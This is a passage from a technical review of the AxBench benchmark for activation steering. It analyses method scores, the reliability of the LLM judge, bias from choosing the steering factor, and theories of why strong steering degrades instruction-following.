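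Prompting scored highest, but still below half of the maximum. More than three-quarters of DiffMean's answers received at least one zero, even though the steering factor was chosen separately for each concept. The mean doesn't show whether those answers missed the concept, ignored the instruction or were incoherent.

Prompting clearly beats LoReFT only on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods nearly tied, with prompting scoring 0.698 and 0.731 on the two concept lists and LoReFT scoring 0.701 and 0.722. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to about 1.07 on both lists, while LoReFT reached only 0.777 and 0.764. The larger model is presumably better at satisfying two requests at once, and this helps prompting most because it states both requests in words.

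Layer choice strongly affected the methods that add a single direction. On Gemma-2-9B, ReFT-r1 fell from 0.630 at layer 20 to 0.401 at layer 31, and DiffMean fell from 0.322 to 0.158. Prompting scored almost the same on the two layers' concept lists, so harder concepts probably don't explain the drop. A mean over both layers understates how well these methods work at a well-chosen layer, but even at layer 20, neither comes close to prompting on this model.

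The SAE result attracted the most attention, partly because the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which could have given them an advantage. SAEs scored 0.074 lower than DiffMean, which only requires computing two averages. This gap is too large to be sampling noise. Each mean score comes from 10,000 test answers, five for each of 500 concepts in four settings. Even if the five answers for a concept always received the same score, the standard error of each mean would be at most about 0.015.

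A low score also doesn't show whether steering had any effect. The unsteered models that Xenos and colleagues tested scored about the same as the SAE mean in AxBench. Unsteered models would probably score lower under AxBench's own judge, since linear probes averaged only 0.098 there. Still, small differences near the bottom of the table are hard to interpret without an unsteered score from the same judge on the same concepts.

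### A starting point from 2025

Some of the lowest scores depended heavily on how the researchers set up the method, most clearly the score for the supervised steering vector. In the follow-up paper, Wu and colleagues again trained a single vector to make the example answers more likely, but they varied the steering factor during training and searched more carefully for good settings. The four scores were 0.663, 0.568, 0.788 and 0.580, with a mean of 0.650, compared with 0.026 in the original paper.

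SAE scores also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept features whose activity matched a tag. With several of these label sets, steering Gemma-2-9B with SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting improved too, possibly because the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret, and it stayed ahead. The concepts were different from the original 500, so this doesn't show that SAEs would match LoRA on the same list, but it suggests that poor labels caused part of the original result.

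Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* includes a separate ranking of steering methods with newer entries. The numbers in this ranking are overall scores, although the caption labels them win rates. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce steering vectors, ranks first with a mean of 0.917, against 0.894 for prompting. However, HyperSteer has results for only two of the four settings, and prompting averages 0.903 on those two, which cuts the lead from 0.023 to 0.014. An SAE method that filters features before steering has a mean of 0.508, also from only two settings, both on the larger model. On those two settings, filtering roughly triples the unfiltered SAE's average of 0.166, but prompting averages 1.07.

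The prompting score has risen too. With newer models, a limit of 768 tokens and a smaller set of 100 concepts, Wu and colleagues reported prompting scores of 1.486 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B. Because the models, token limit and concepts all changed, it is unclear how much of the increase came from better models. But a steering method that scores 0.894 today only matches the score that prompting achieved on two small models in early 2025.

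## Whether the scores measure what they are named for

AxBench ranks steering methods by an LLM judge's grades, so its rankings reflect only what those grades measure. Of these grades, the instruct score matches its name least closely.

### Topic and obedience

The judge rates only whether the answer and the request share a topic, although the score's name suggests that it measures whether the model did as it was told. If a user asks for an explanation of natural selection in two sentences, without technical terms, five paragraphs of population genetics could still earn a 2 despite breaking both conditions. An explanation that gets natural selection backwards could also earn a 2.

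This matters more for some requests than for others. If the user only asks what natural selection is, an answer on the right topic will usually meet most of the request. But a steered model could plausibly stop following a word limit or a required format long before its answers go off topic, and the instruct score wouldn't reflect that failure until they did.

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, measures the part that AxBench leaves out. Its prompts include conditions that a program can check, such as a word count, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every condition in its prompt. Yang and colleagues report IFEval accuracy alongside a topical grade like AxBench's, as a separate measure, and leave it out of the overall score. It would be hard to include because IFEval comes with its own prompts, so the judge grades a different set of answers and the two results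 can't be combined answer by answer.

A program can count words but can't check whether they explain anything. Some concepts also make a checkable condition impossible to meet. Steering toward commas, for example, breaks any request that forbids them, so a low IFEval score may then mean the steering worked. Neither measure gives a correct explanation more credit than a wrong one of the same length on the same topic.

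### Presence of the concept

Wu and colleagues in effect tested the concept judge when they included it in a comparison of methods for detecting concepts in text. They ran it on texts with known labels. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. The judge's average AUROC was 0.929, which means it rated a text with the concept above a text without it about 93% of the time, counting ties as half.

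That is good but not remarkable, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The test was also easy in one respect, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the texts with the concept and judged them, so it was judging texts that reflected its own version of each concept.

The result supports the distinction between a 0 and a higher grade, but the distinction between a 1 and a 2 is less clear. Under the prompt, the judge must ignore logical coherence but give a 2 only if the answer integrates the concept naturally, which is hard to judge without considering coherence. In one of AxBench's samples, a model steered toward positive sentiments describes birds with sunset-coloured feathers whose calls bring joy to onlookers. Almost every sentence expresses the concept, yet the judge gave it a 1, the same grade as the prompted answer about nature as an artist, which expresses the concept much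 more faintly. If the printed ratings are right, the scale barely distinguishes answers that express the concept in a few phrases from answers that express it throughout.

A judge's score for one quality might also reflect how good the answer is overall. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), fifteen people rated the quality of analogies in 90 answers without knowing how the researchers had produced each one. Their ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's score for analogy quality as with its scores for fluency or instruction-following, so the analogy score tracked something more specific than good writing. AxBench uses a different judge and different criteria, but the same comparison would work for its concept score.

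### Fluency and unfinished answers

Wu and colleagues added the fluency score because a model could otherwise get credit for incoherent snippets that touch on the concept and the request. The prompts for all three scores call the text a "sentence fragment". According to Xenos and colleagues, that wording predates the benchmark's use of instructions and confuses people reading a formatted reply.

AxBench's answers are assistant replies, often with headings and lists, and many stop at the 128-token limit. Under the prompt, the judge should disregard completeness but consider awkward transitions and repetitive structures, and an ordinary bulleted list could seem to have both. There is a hint of a problem in the published samples. One answer stops just after the "2." of a numbered list and gets a 1 for fluency, with no other obvious fault, while the prompted answer breaks off mid-sentence and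 gets a 2.

### Checks against people

The human study by Xenos and colleagues tests each of the judge's grades separately. Twenty-three people rated the 296 answers, which came from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Each answer appeared on three screens, and raters could not go back. They first saw the answer alone and rated its fluency. Then the request appeared, and they rated how closely the answer related to it. The concept appeared last, and they graded the answer on that too. This order stops raters from lowering the fluency rating because an answer is off-topic. It also gives them roughly the same information as each of AxBench's judges, except that people had already read the request when they graded the concept.

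| Grade | Agreement between people (Gwet's AC2) | Correlation between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.508 | 0.548 |
| Instruction | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Fluency | 0.780 | 0.194 |

AC2 measures agreement, allowing for chance, and 1 is perfect. The judge's grades agreed moderately well with people's grades for the concept and the instruction. For fluency, people mostly agreed with each other, but the judge's grades hardly matched theirs.

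Xenos and colleagues attribute this to calibration. The judge was stricter than people, whose fluency grades were 0.33 higher on average. People also gave most answers the top grade, and so little variation tends to lower a correlation. Both points are fair, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. If the judge had ranked the answers as people did and only applied a stricter threshold, the correlation could still have been around 0.4. So the judge and the people seem to have penalised different answers. Some of this is noise, since most answers had only one human rater. Some of it may come from the wording of the instructions, because people were told to ignore headings, lists and other formatting, and the judge was not.

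The judge's average scores matched people's much more closely than its individual grades did. People and the judge ranked the five sets of answers in the same order, and both gave the leading method an average of 1.01. Errors that don't favour any one method tend to cancel out over 60 answers per method, so the judge can be useful for comparing methods even when its grade for a single answer is doubtful.

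Prompting was not among the five, so the study doesn't test the judge on AxBench's main finding. The raters in *From Geometry to Behavior* did compare prompting with steering. For analogy quality, they gave prompted answers an average of 3.80, steered answers 3.16 and literal answers 1.32. The judge ranked them in the same order. This gives the finding some support, but the comparison covers a rhetorical device rather than AxBench's assorted topics.

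Agreement with people also can't show that the instruct score measures whether an answer follows the instruction. Xenos and colleagues told their raters to consider only whether an answer was about what the user had asked, and to ignore whether it was correct, complete or useful. The correlation of 0.548 therefore supports the score as a measure of whether an answer is on topic, but not of whether it follows the instruction, which nobody rated.

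### Rewritten criteria

Two groups of researchers rewrote all three sets of criteria in 2026, one for a new benchmark and the other for a study of how models represent related concepts. These are the requirements for full marks:

| Grade | Wu and colleagues | *MAxBench* | *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Full and natural integration | A word for the concept, used in its intended sense | The concept is a central or recurring feature |
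| Instruction | Clearly and directly related topic | A clear attempt at the task, or a plausible start | A direct attempt at the task |
| Fluency | Fluent and almost perfect | Natural and readable, with minor errors allowed | No grammar errors or looping phrases |

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* uses a new fluency prompt because the judge should grade complete responses instead of sentence fragments, and its instructions need to mention that a token limit may have cut responses short. An answer that stops mid-word still gets a 0, as a sign of real failure. This is questionable because a token can be part of a word, so the token limit can also cut an answer off mid-word.

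Some of the changes in *MAxBench* seem to follow from how it steers. Its six concepts are categories such as animals and vehicles, so each has its own judge prompt, with rules for words with a second meaning. A Jaguar car, for example, earns a 1 for animals. *MAxBench* also reduces the steering strength as the answer goes on, which should concentrate any damage at the beginning. Its fluency judge gives an answer a 0 if the opening is badly garbled, even if the rest is fluent.

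Both rewrites base the score on whether the answer attempts the task instead of whether it shares the instruction's topic, which is closer to what the name "instruct score" suggests. An essay about recipes would no longer get full marks when the user wanted a recipe. *MAxBench* also gives a 1 to an answer that visibly breaks a required format in a way the rest of the answer can't repair. But neither set of criteria covers the quality of the answer. The *MAxBench* prompt specifically allows wrong facts and wrong ingredients, so the Golden Gate pretzel recipe would probably still get a 2, even with bridge bricks in it.

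One rewrite made the concept score more lenient, and the other made it stricter. If the concept is animals, a recipe that mentions a horse once gets a 2 from the lenient judge and a 1 from the strict judge, which counts a passing mention as partial. Under the stricter rule, an answer that serves the user and includes the concept once can't get full marks, while an answer that keeps returning to the concept can. The grading therefore creates some of the conflict between the concept and the instruction.

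A few concepts, unlike most, have a fixed form that a program can search for, so they don't need a judge. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* includes steering vectors for individual temperatures, and a program can look for the right number in the answer. For Fahrenheit temperatures, the success rate on this check peaked at 20%, at layer 10. At the same layer, 23% of the vectors scored above 0.5 with the judge. The two percentages measure different things, but both suggest that steering toward an exact temperature usually fails.

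### How the choice of factor changes the result

A method's score also depends on the steering factor used. AxBench uses half of the requests to choose a factor for each concept and reports the score on the other half. When Yang and colleagues test how well steering carries over to other languages or to smaller training sets, they choose one factor per method for all concepts. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* uses each vector's highest score across all factors.

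Suppose a method produces these mean overall scores for two concepts:

| | Factor 0.6 | Factor 1.0 | Factor 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A, first five answers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Concept A, other five answers | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Concept B, first five answers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Concept B, other five answers | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The same method and answers give three different results, depending on how the factor is chosen and which answers are scored. AxBench would use the first five answers to choose a factor of 1.4 for concept A and 0.6 for concept B. The other five answers score 0.7 for both concepts, so the result is 0.70. If both concepts must share a single factor, the best average over all the answers is 0.55, at a factor of 1.0. Taking each concept's best average over all ten answers gives 0.80.

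Using a single factor for all concepts lowers scores most when the concepts need very different strengths. It is a fair test for an operator who wants to steer toward new concepts without tuning each one, whereas AxBench's rule suits an operator who can try a few requests first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they choose the factor on the same data they use for evaluation, which may make the results somewhat optimistic. The effect should be small, because they choose only one factor per method across hundreds of concepts, so a factor is unlikely to score well by chance.

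Taking the best score for each concept leaves much more room for chance to inflate the result. If a vector works equally well at 15 factors, with half of its answers scoring 1.5 and the rest 0, its true mean is 0.75. But with 12 independent answers at each factor, the highest of the 15 averages would typically be about 1.1. Prompting has no factor and would get no such boost, so this rule would be unfair for comparing steering with prompting. The rule is reasonable in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, which uses the score mainly to confirm that the vectors can bring in their concepts at all. To compare models, the researchers rescored the smallest one on the same nine factors and six requests as the others.

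The same kind of luck can affect scores less visibly. Xenos and colleagues cross-validate the other settings of their own method, but then choose the steering strength that scores highest. Wu and colleagues may instead have underestimated performance, as they acknowledge, because they held the factor constant when tuning the training settings of methods that only steer.

### Equal weights and the zero rule

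The case for the zero rule is that nothing should make up for a complete failure on one grade. Equal weights are simple and prevent researchers from choosing weights that favour their own method.

But equal weights imply that users care equally about each loss. An otherwise perfect answer scores 1.5 whether its phrasing is slightly awkward or it only touches on the request. Most users would surely prefer the awkward one. Fluency also counts as much as each of the other two grades, even though the judge and people agreed least on it.

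The zero rule can turn a small judging error into a large one. If the judge wrongly gave a 0 on each grade 5% of the time, independently, a good answer would have a 14% chance of an overall score of 0. Wu and colleagues ran the judge, GPT-4o-mini, at a temperature of 1, so the same answer could randomly get different grades on two runs. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces this random variation, but mistaken zeros still lower the average.

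Without the zero rule, though, a composite score can hide how often a method fails, as the four-grade score in *MAxBench* does. Its added grade, diversity, describes a set of answers, so the score can't be calculated for each answer in the usual way. On Gemma-3-1B, ReFT-r1, a single trained direction, had an average concept score of 0.34, which means that at least two-thirds of its answers lacked the concept. Its three-grade score was 0.24, but its four-grade score was 0.68. Applying a zero rule to each answer would not allow a score that high, so the four-grade score must combine averages.

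For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues instead report the strongest expression of the target that a method reaches while fluency and adherence to the task both stay above 85 out of 100. This makes quality a requirement, which is probably closer to how a company would choose a setting. The cutoff is arbitrary, and a method that reaches 84 gets no credit, so they repeat the comparison with other cutoffs and find that their own method still leads.

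Publishing the three grades separately avoids some of these choices. These are results from *MAxBench* for Gemma-3-1B, where the second method extends DiffMean from one direction to several:

| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Three-grade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.67 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 0.61 |
| Extended DiffMean | 1.64 | 1.43 | 1.87 | 1.22 |

Steering looks twice as good as prompting in the last column, but the other columns show that this small model often leaves out the concept when prompted for it and otherwise answers well, while steering brings in the concept but makes the answers somewhat less relevant. An operator who can tolerate a missing concept but not a poor answer might reasonably choose prompting. On larger models, prompting also does better overall. Across all the steered outputs in the benchmark, higher concept scores tended to go with lower instruction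 scores, which a composite score doesn't show.

Separate averages still don't show how often a single answer succeeds on every count, so it helps to report that share too. Xenos and colleagues do this for two of the grades in long conversations. In the opening turns with DiffMean steering, 51% of replies contained the concept and 65% were at least somewhat fluent, but only 36% met both criteria.

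### An older judge and small models

AxBench's judge is the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Later researchers have often used other models as judges, and the study with 296 answers used Qwen2.5-32B. That study therefore supports using Qwen2.5-32B with AxBench's prompts, but it only indirectly supports using GPT-4o-mini.

Getting the same result from a second judge is not enough to fill the gap, because both judges can make the same mistakes. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), ratings from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, but only 0.275 and 0.340 with people's ratings. On average, their scores were also about 23 and 10 points higher than people's. These judges are smaller than the Qwen model that Xenos and colleagues used, so the figures don't estimate its accuracy.

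Most of the steered models are also small, with nine billion parameters or fewer. Their answers contain broken text or miss the concept often enough that a three-point scale can pick up large differences. Stronger models are likely to write fluently and stay on topic almost every time, and even Gemma-3-1B reached the maximum fluency score when *MAxBench* prompted it. Once the fluency and instruction grades are both at the maximum, only the concept grade can change the overall score. A model could then get full marks for an answer about fixed assets and enzymes that never explains what a fixed asset is.

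## Why stronger steering loses the instruction

Wu and colleagues ran each of AxBench's activation-steering methods at 14 steering factors. As steering got stronger, the instruct score fell steadily for every method. The concept score rose more or less throughout the sweep at the later layer of each model, but at the earlier layer it rose and then fell.

Plotting the concept score against the instruct score as steering strength varies gives a trade-off curve for each method. ReFT-r1, the single trained direction, had the highest concept score at any given instruct score. A better direction therefore improves the trade-off, but no method could steer more strongly without lowering its instruct score. Because that score measures only whether an answer is on topic, the drop means that answers were moving away from the subject of the instruction.

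Clamping, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, gave a stranger result. In AxBench, the target for the SAE feature's activity is the steering factor times its maximum activity m. With z for the feature's current activity and d for its direction:

h ← h + (factor × m − z)d

For an inactive feature, z is 0, so a small factor should have a small effect. Wu and colleagues tried factors from 0.4 to 100 and found that small ones acted much like large ones, raising the concept score and lowering the instruct score. They call this an odd trend and don't explain it.

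The printed formula may help explain the trend. It uses z before the step that sets inactive features to zero, so z can be negative. If the code does the same, even a small factor could give a sizeable push. Clamping also turns a feature down when it is already more active than the target, but this seems a less likely explanation because it should lower the concept score. A variant that can only raise the activity also had almost the same overall score as ordinary clamping, 0.090 against 0.088. Adding the feature's direction scored 0.165. The differences behind the trend are also small, since the concept scores in this comparison stayed below about 0.5 out of 2.

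### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out mathematically what a larger α should do. They began with a simplified language model whose vocabulary is divided into equal groups of tokens, one for each concept. Their example has nine tokens: three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. The text so far contains tokens from only one group, and each token is more likely to come next if the text is from its own group than if it is from another.

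The simplified model gives each text a vector h, multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for every token, and turns the scores into probabilities. It has no attention or stacked layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that training has made these probabilities match the data exactly. They acknowledge that real texts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

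Steering this model with a DiffMean vector has a simple effect. It multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on α, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

steered probability ∝ original probability × exp(αM)

M is the token's average log-probability after the texts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after the texts without it. It is positive for tokens that belong to the concept and zero or negative for other tokens.

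Suppose a model is writing the pretzel recipe while being steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge, and only three words can come next. "Salt" has an M of 0, "fog" has 1 and "bridge" has 2. With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives:

| α | "salt" | "fog" | "bridge" | "fog" or "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 23% | 42% | 65% |
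| 3 | 9% | 15% | 76% | 91% |
| 5 | under 1% | 3% | 97% | over 99% |

"Fog" first becomes more likely, then less likely, even though it belongs to the concept. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average climbs as α grows and passes 1 just before α = 2, when "fog" starts losing probability to "bridge". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities keep rising, and those with the lowest, whose probabilities fall from the start.

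The last column follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as it approaches 100%. This is the paper's general result for the target concept. The probabilities of most other concepts eventually fall to zero. One sentence in the paper describes them as returning to their unsteered values, but the theorem and its proof both give zero. Probabilities must add up to 1, so in this model the words that a recipe needs become rarer as words about the bridge become more common.

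An earlier theory by Park and colleagues (2024) predicted that steering would not change the probability of other concepts. It assumed that the directions for different concepts are at right angles and that the steering vector exactly matches the concept's true direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that these assumptions explain part of the disagreement. They suggest that steering can leave a concept unaffected if its direction is nearly at right angles to the vector, but will affect concepts whose representations overlap. A DiffMean vector that captures travel writing along with the bridge would be an example.

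### Why small strengths are cheap

To measure the overall damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts real text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over the training text, and for α close to zero:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × α² × average variance of M

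The variance measures how much M differs among the tokens that could plausibly come next. If steering favoured all of them equally, the predictions would not change. There is no linear term in α because the unsteered model already predicts this text as well as it can, so a tiny amount of steering in either direction barely affects how well it predicts the text.

In the pretzel example, a strength of 0.1 increases the loss by about 0.0008 and a strength of 0.2 increases it by about 0.0032. The probability of a word about the bridge rises from 10% without steering to 11.1% at the first strength and 12.4% at the second. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly doubles the gain in probability but quadruples the added loss. Gentle steering adds relatively little loss, but each further increase in strength adds more than the last.

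Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This is true of average loss on the training text, but weak steering can still improve performance on a particular task. Higher loss also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. A model that mentions the bridge more often will be worse at predicting text that never mentions it, even if all its answers are excellent.

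### How normalisation drowns out the prompt

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, a step that modern transformers repeat many times. Before each attention or feed-forward block, and once more before the final prediction, the transformer rescales each token's residual-stream vector to a standard length. The blocks therefore respond to the vector's direction and not to its size. (The transformer also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which doesn't affect the argument.)

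Suppose an engineer adds αv at one layer. The later blocks add their own outputs to the stream, so the vector at the end of the network is:

final vector = h + αv + R

R is the sum of everything that the later blocks add. Each block works on a vector of standard length, so its output can only be so large, however large α is. The original vector h doesn't grow either. As α increases, αv therefore becomes by far the largest part of the final vector, which points closer and closer to the direction of v. The last normalisation step removes the vector's length, leaving little except that direction.

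The prompt can affect the result only through h and R, so at a large enough α the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. This conclusion applies to real transformers, unlike the theorems about the simplified model.

An invented example shows how this happens. One prompt produces the vector (3, 0, 0), another produces (0, 3, 0), and the steering vector is (0, 0, 1). Steering at strength α changes the two prompts' vectors to (3, 0, α) and (0, 3, α). Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way, is then α²/(α² + 9).

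| α | First prompt, rescaled to length 1 | Second prompt, rescaled to length 1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 |
| 12 | (0.24, 0, 0.97) | (0, 0.24, 0.97) | 0.94 |
| 30 | (0.10, 0, 1.00) | (0, 0.10, 1.00) | 0.99 |

The steered vectors still contain information about the request. Before rescaling, they differ by (3, −3, 0) at every strength. Rescaling shrinks this difference along with everything else, to a tenth of its original size at α = 30. The later layers learned to tell requests apart by differences of the usual size, and the ones they now receive are much smaller. The α needed for this much shrinking depends on the length of αv compared with h. In the example, αv and h are equally long at α = 3, where the similarity between the steered vectors is 0.5.

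A language model's input includes both the request and the part of the answer it has already written. At an extreme steering strength, neither affects the next token, so the model draws every token from the same fixed set of probabilities. If a few tokens have most of the probability, the model repeats a short list of words until it reaches the token limit, which is a common form of broken text.

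The result describes what happens in the limit, where the model loses all of its context. It doesn't explain why an answer would stop following the instruction before it stops being fluent. One possible reason is that nearby words restrict the grammar of the next token more strongly than the request usually restricts its topic. Moderate steering could then change the topic and leave the sentence grammatical.

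The limit suggests why the concept score eventually fell at AxBench's earlier layers. At very high strengths, the later layers have little effect, and the model turns v almost directly into words. A vector from a late layer is already close to the form the model uses to choose words, so it should still produce words about the concept. A vector from an earlier layer may depend on further processing, which contributes very little when α is large. But the sweep may also have stopped too soon to show a decline at the later layers, because AxBench scales α to the concept's maximum activation rather than to the length of the residual-stream vector.

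The proof assumes that the push reaches every token position, so it doesn't cover methods that leave some tokens unsteered.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with nine million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered toward 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine. They computed each steering vector from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without, though steering also worked with ten of each.

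The predictions about loss were the best supported. On a million tokens of web text, every model's loss curve was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. Normalisation should produce this levelling off, because once a model makes the same prediction after every text, increasing α further can hardly raise the loss. Steering toward evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%.

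Individual token probabilities also mostly behaved as predicted. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tracked the eight most likely tokens at α = 200 and found that as α increased, the probabilities of most rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. For joy, these tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For lying, they included "absurd", "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual", which are only loosely connected to the concept.

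Steering at early layers produced winning tokens that were less related to the concept. The simplified model requires the winning tokens to be the ones with the most extreme values of M, which was true at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers. This makes sense because the simplified model turns the steered vector directly into words, so it describes steering at the end of a network better than steering in the middle, where people usually do it.

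The predicted S-shaped curve for the target concept had the weakest support. To estimate the curve, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. They call the prediction partially verified. The curves were erratic at early layers, less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models, and messier for the concept of lying than for joy.

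Some curves dipped in the middle. One cause was that a punctuation mark could become the most likely next token, so the output degenerated. Another was that the judge mistook related words for the concept. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, words like "cold" and "sad" appeared first, and the judge counted them as evil. The curve therefore rose early, then fell before the output actually expressed evil. Adding examples of such near misses to the judge's prompt removed most of the false early rise.

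The judge's original prompt was also very lenient, since any word linked to the concept was enough, even in nonsensical text. A model that printed "happiness" a hundred times would count as a complete success. These curves therefore show whether words about the concept appear, and could stay high at steering strengths where AxBench's concept score would drop.

None of these experiments measured whether the answers followed the instruction. The theory shows that strong enough steering must make the prompt irrelevant, and the loss curves are consistent with that. But it is an inference that this effect makes answers go off topic at the moderate strengths people use.

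### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a different explanation. They treat the model as if it were estimating which concept applies to the current text. The prompt supplies evidence, while steering changes the prior, which is how likely the concept seemed before any evidence. Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't:

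log-odds = starting value + a × α + evidence from the prompt

The constant a reflects how strongly the vector affects the model. Suppose the starting value and the pretzel request together put the log-odds of the bridge at −4, a probability of about 2%. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to 12%, adding 4 raises it to 50%, and adding 6 to 88%. The same increase in strength can change the probability by very different amounts, so the model can switch abruptly from one behaviour to the other.

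A request that starts at −6 would need a stronger push to reach the same point. This could help explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, treats this inconsistency as evidence against a single direction that works on every prompt. Under the belief account, the direction could be the same for all prompts and only the starting point would differ.

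Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by asking the model whether a statement was something it would say. The target was one of five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Before each question, they showed the model between 0 and 128 other questions with answers that fit the persona. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the rest.

The formula has four constants for each persona, fitted to average results from Llama-3.1-8B at 29 steering strengths and 25 different numbers of examples. When fitted to only some of the strengths, it predicted the model's behaviour at the others with a correlation of 0.98. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before it adopted the persona at a given strength. It describes averages over 100 samples, not individual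 answers.

For mild steering, the belief account closely resembles the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Multiplying a probability by exp(αM) is the same as adding αM to its logarithm, so in both cases steering adds a term and leaves the prompt's contribution unchanged. The model stops following the request only because the steering term outweighs it, and a more emphatic request could restore the balance. Normalisation instead reduces the influence of the prompt itself.

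The belief account doesn't easily explain why steering loses the instruction when an answer could both express the concept and follow the instruction. A persona question has only two possible answers, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. But a recipe can mention a bridge, so a stronger belief that the text is about the bridge doesn't have to remove the recipe. The account would also need the assumption that the model treats "a text about the bridge" and "a reply to this request" as competing descriptions of what it is writing. That is plausible, because very few of the documents a model learns from fit both descriptions.

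Bigelow and colleagues also found that their formula works only within a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the S-shaped curve held between −3 and 3 for some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Outside these ranges, the model's answers moved toward chance, even after a long series of examples. They attribute this to very strong steering pushing the vectors into a region where the model's beliefs are no longer defined.

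Normalisation would also produce chance-level results. If the model's answer no longer depends on the question, it will match a persona half the time, because half of the matching answers are "Yes" and half are "No". The long series of examples makes this explanation more convincing, since under the belief account so much evidence should have outweighed the steering or reinforced it.

### One vector, four behaviours

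Changing a steering vector's strength, α, can change which task the model performs. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. Each strength brings out its own task and not the other three. So a larger α doesn't always give more of the same thing, as it should if the direction represents a concept.

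In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Adding them steers it toward a third task, unrelated to either. He presents the two results as counterexamples to two principles that Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, set out in 2024: the size of a vector represents a feature's intensity, and adding vectors combines their features.

Normalisation may explain how one vector can do this. In the example with three numbers, raising α turns the rescaled vector from (1, 0, 0) toward (0, 0, 1), so a change in strength reaches the later layers as a change in direction. These layers are highly nonlinear and can respond quite differently to different directions between the two. As α grows without limit, the rescaled vector approaches a single direction, so the four strengths Hewitt found must all be low enough for the original vector to still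 affect the result.

Hewitt used an optimiser to search for vectors that produce exactly this behaviour, so one could object that they are artificial. He replies that there is no good reason to call DiffMean or SAE vectors more natural, and that vectors trained by an optimiser steer better while preserving quality. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

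That is a fair objection to treating the linear representation hypothesis as a general law, but it matters less when choosing a strength for an ordinary steering vector. A successful search shows that such vectors exist, but not how often one would turn up by accident. The close fit that Bigelow and colleagues found suggests that DiffMean vectors behave much like volume controls within a limited range. Hewitt himself accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

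Ordinary vectors show milder signs of the same problem, though. The vector for evil produced "cold" and "sad" before it produced anything evil. Even in the simplified model, the mix of words changes with α because different tokens peak at different strengths. The problem is more of a concern for trained vectors, since a vector trained at one strength may behave differently at another.

### Telling the explanations apart

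An experimenter could investigate why the instruction is lost by adding random vectors and concept vectors of the same length at the same layer, then comparing how quickly the instruct score falls. If normalisation is the cause, the score should fall at a similar rate for both, because any sufficiently long vector should have this effect, whether or not it represents a concept. If competition between beliefs is the cause, the score should fall much more slowly for random vectors, because a random direction should favour no particular concept and leave the request mostly intact.

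Another test is to hold the steering strength fixed and make the request more emphatic, for example by repeating it or adding examples of good answers. If the model then followed the instruction again, that would favour the belief account. In the persona experiments, which are already a version of this test, additional examples had the predicted effect within the limited range of strengths but did not help beyond it. Competition between concepts therefore better explains fluent answers that ignore the instruction, and normalisation better explains broken text, although persona questions are very different from open-ended requests.

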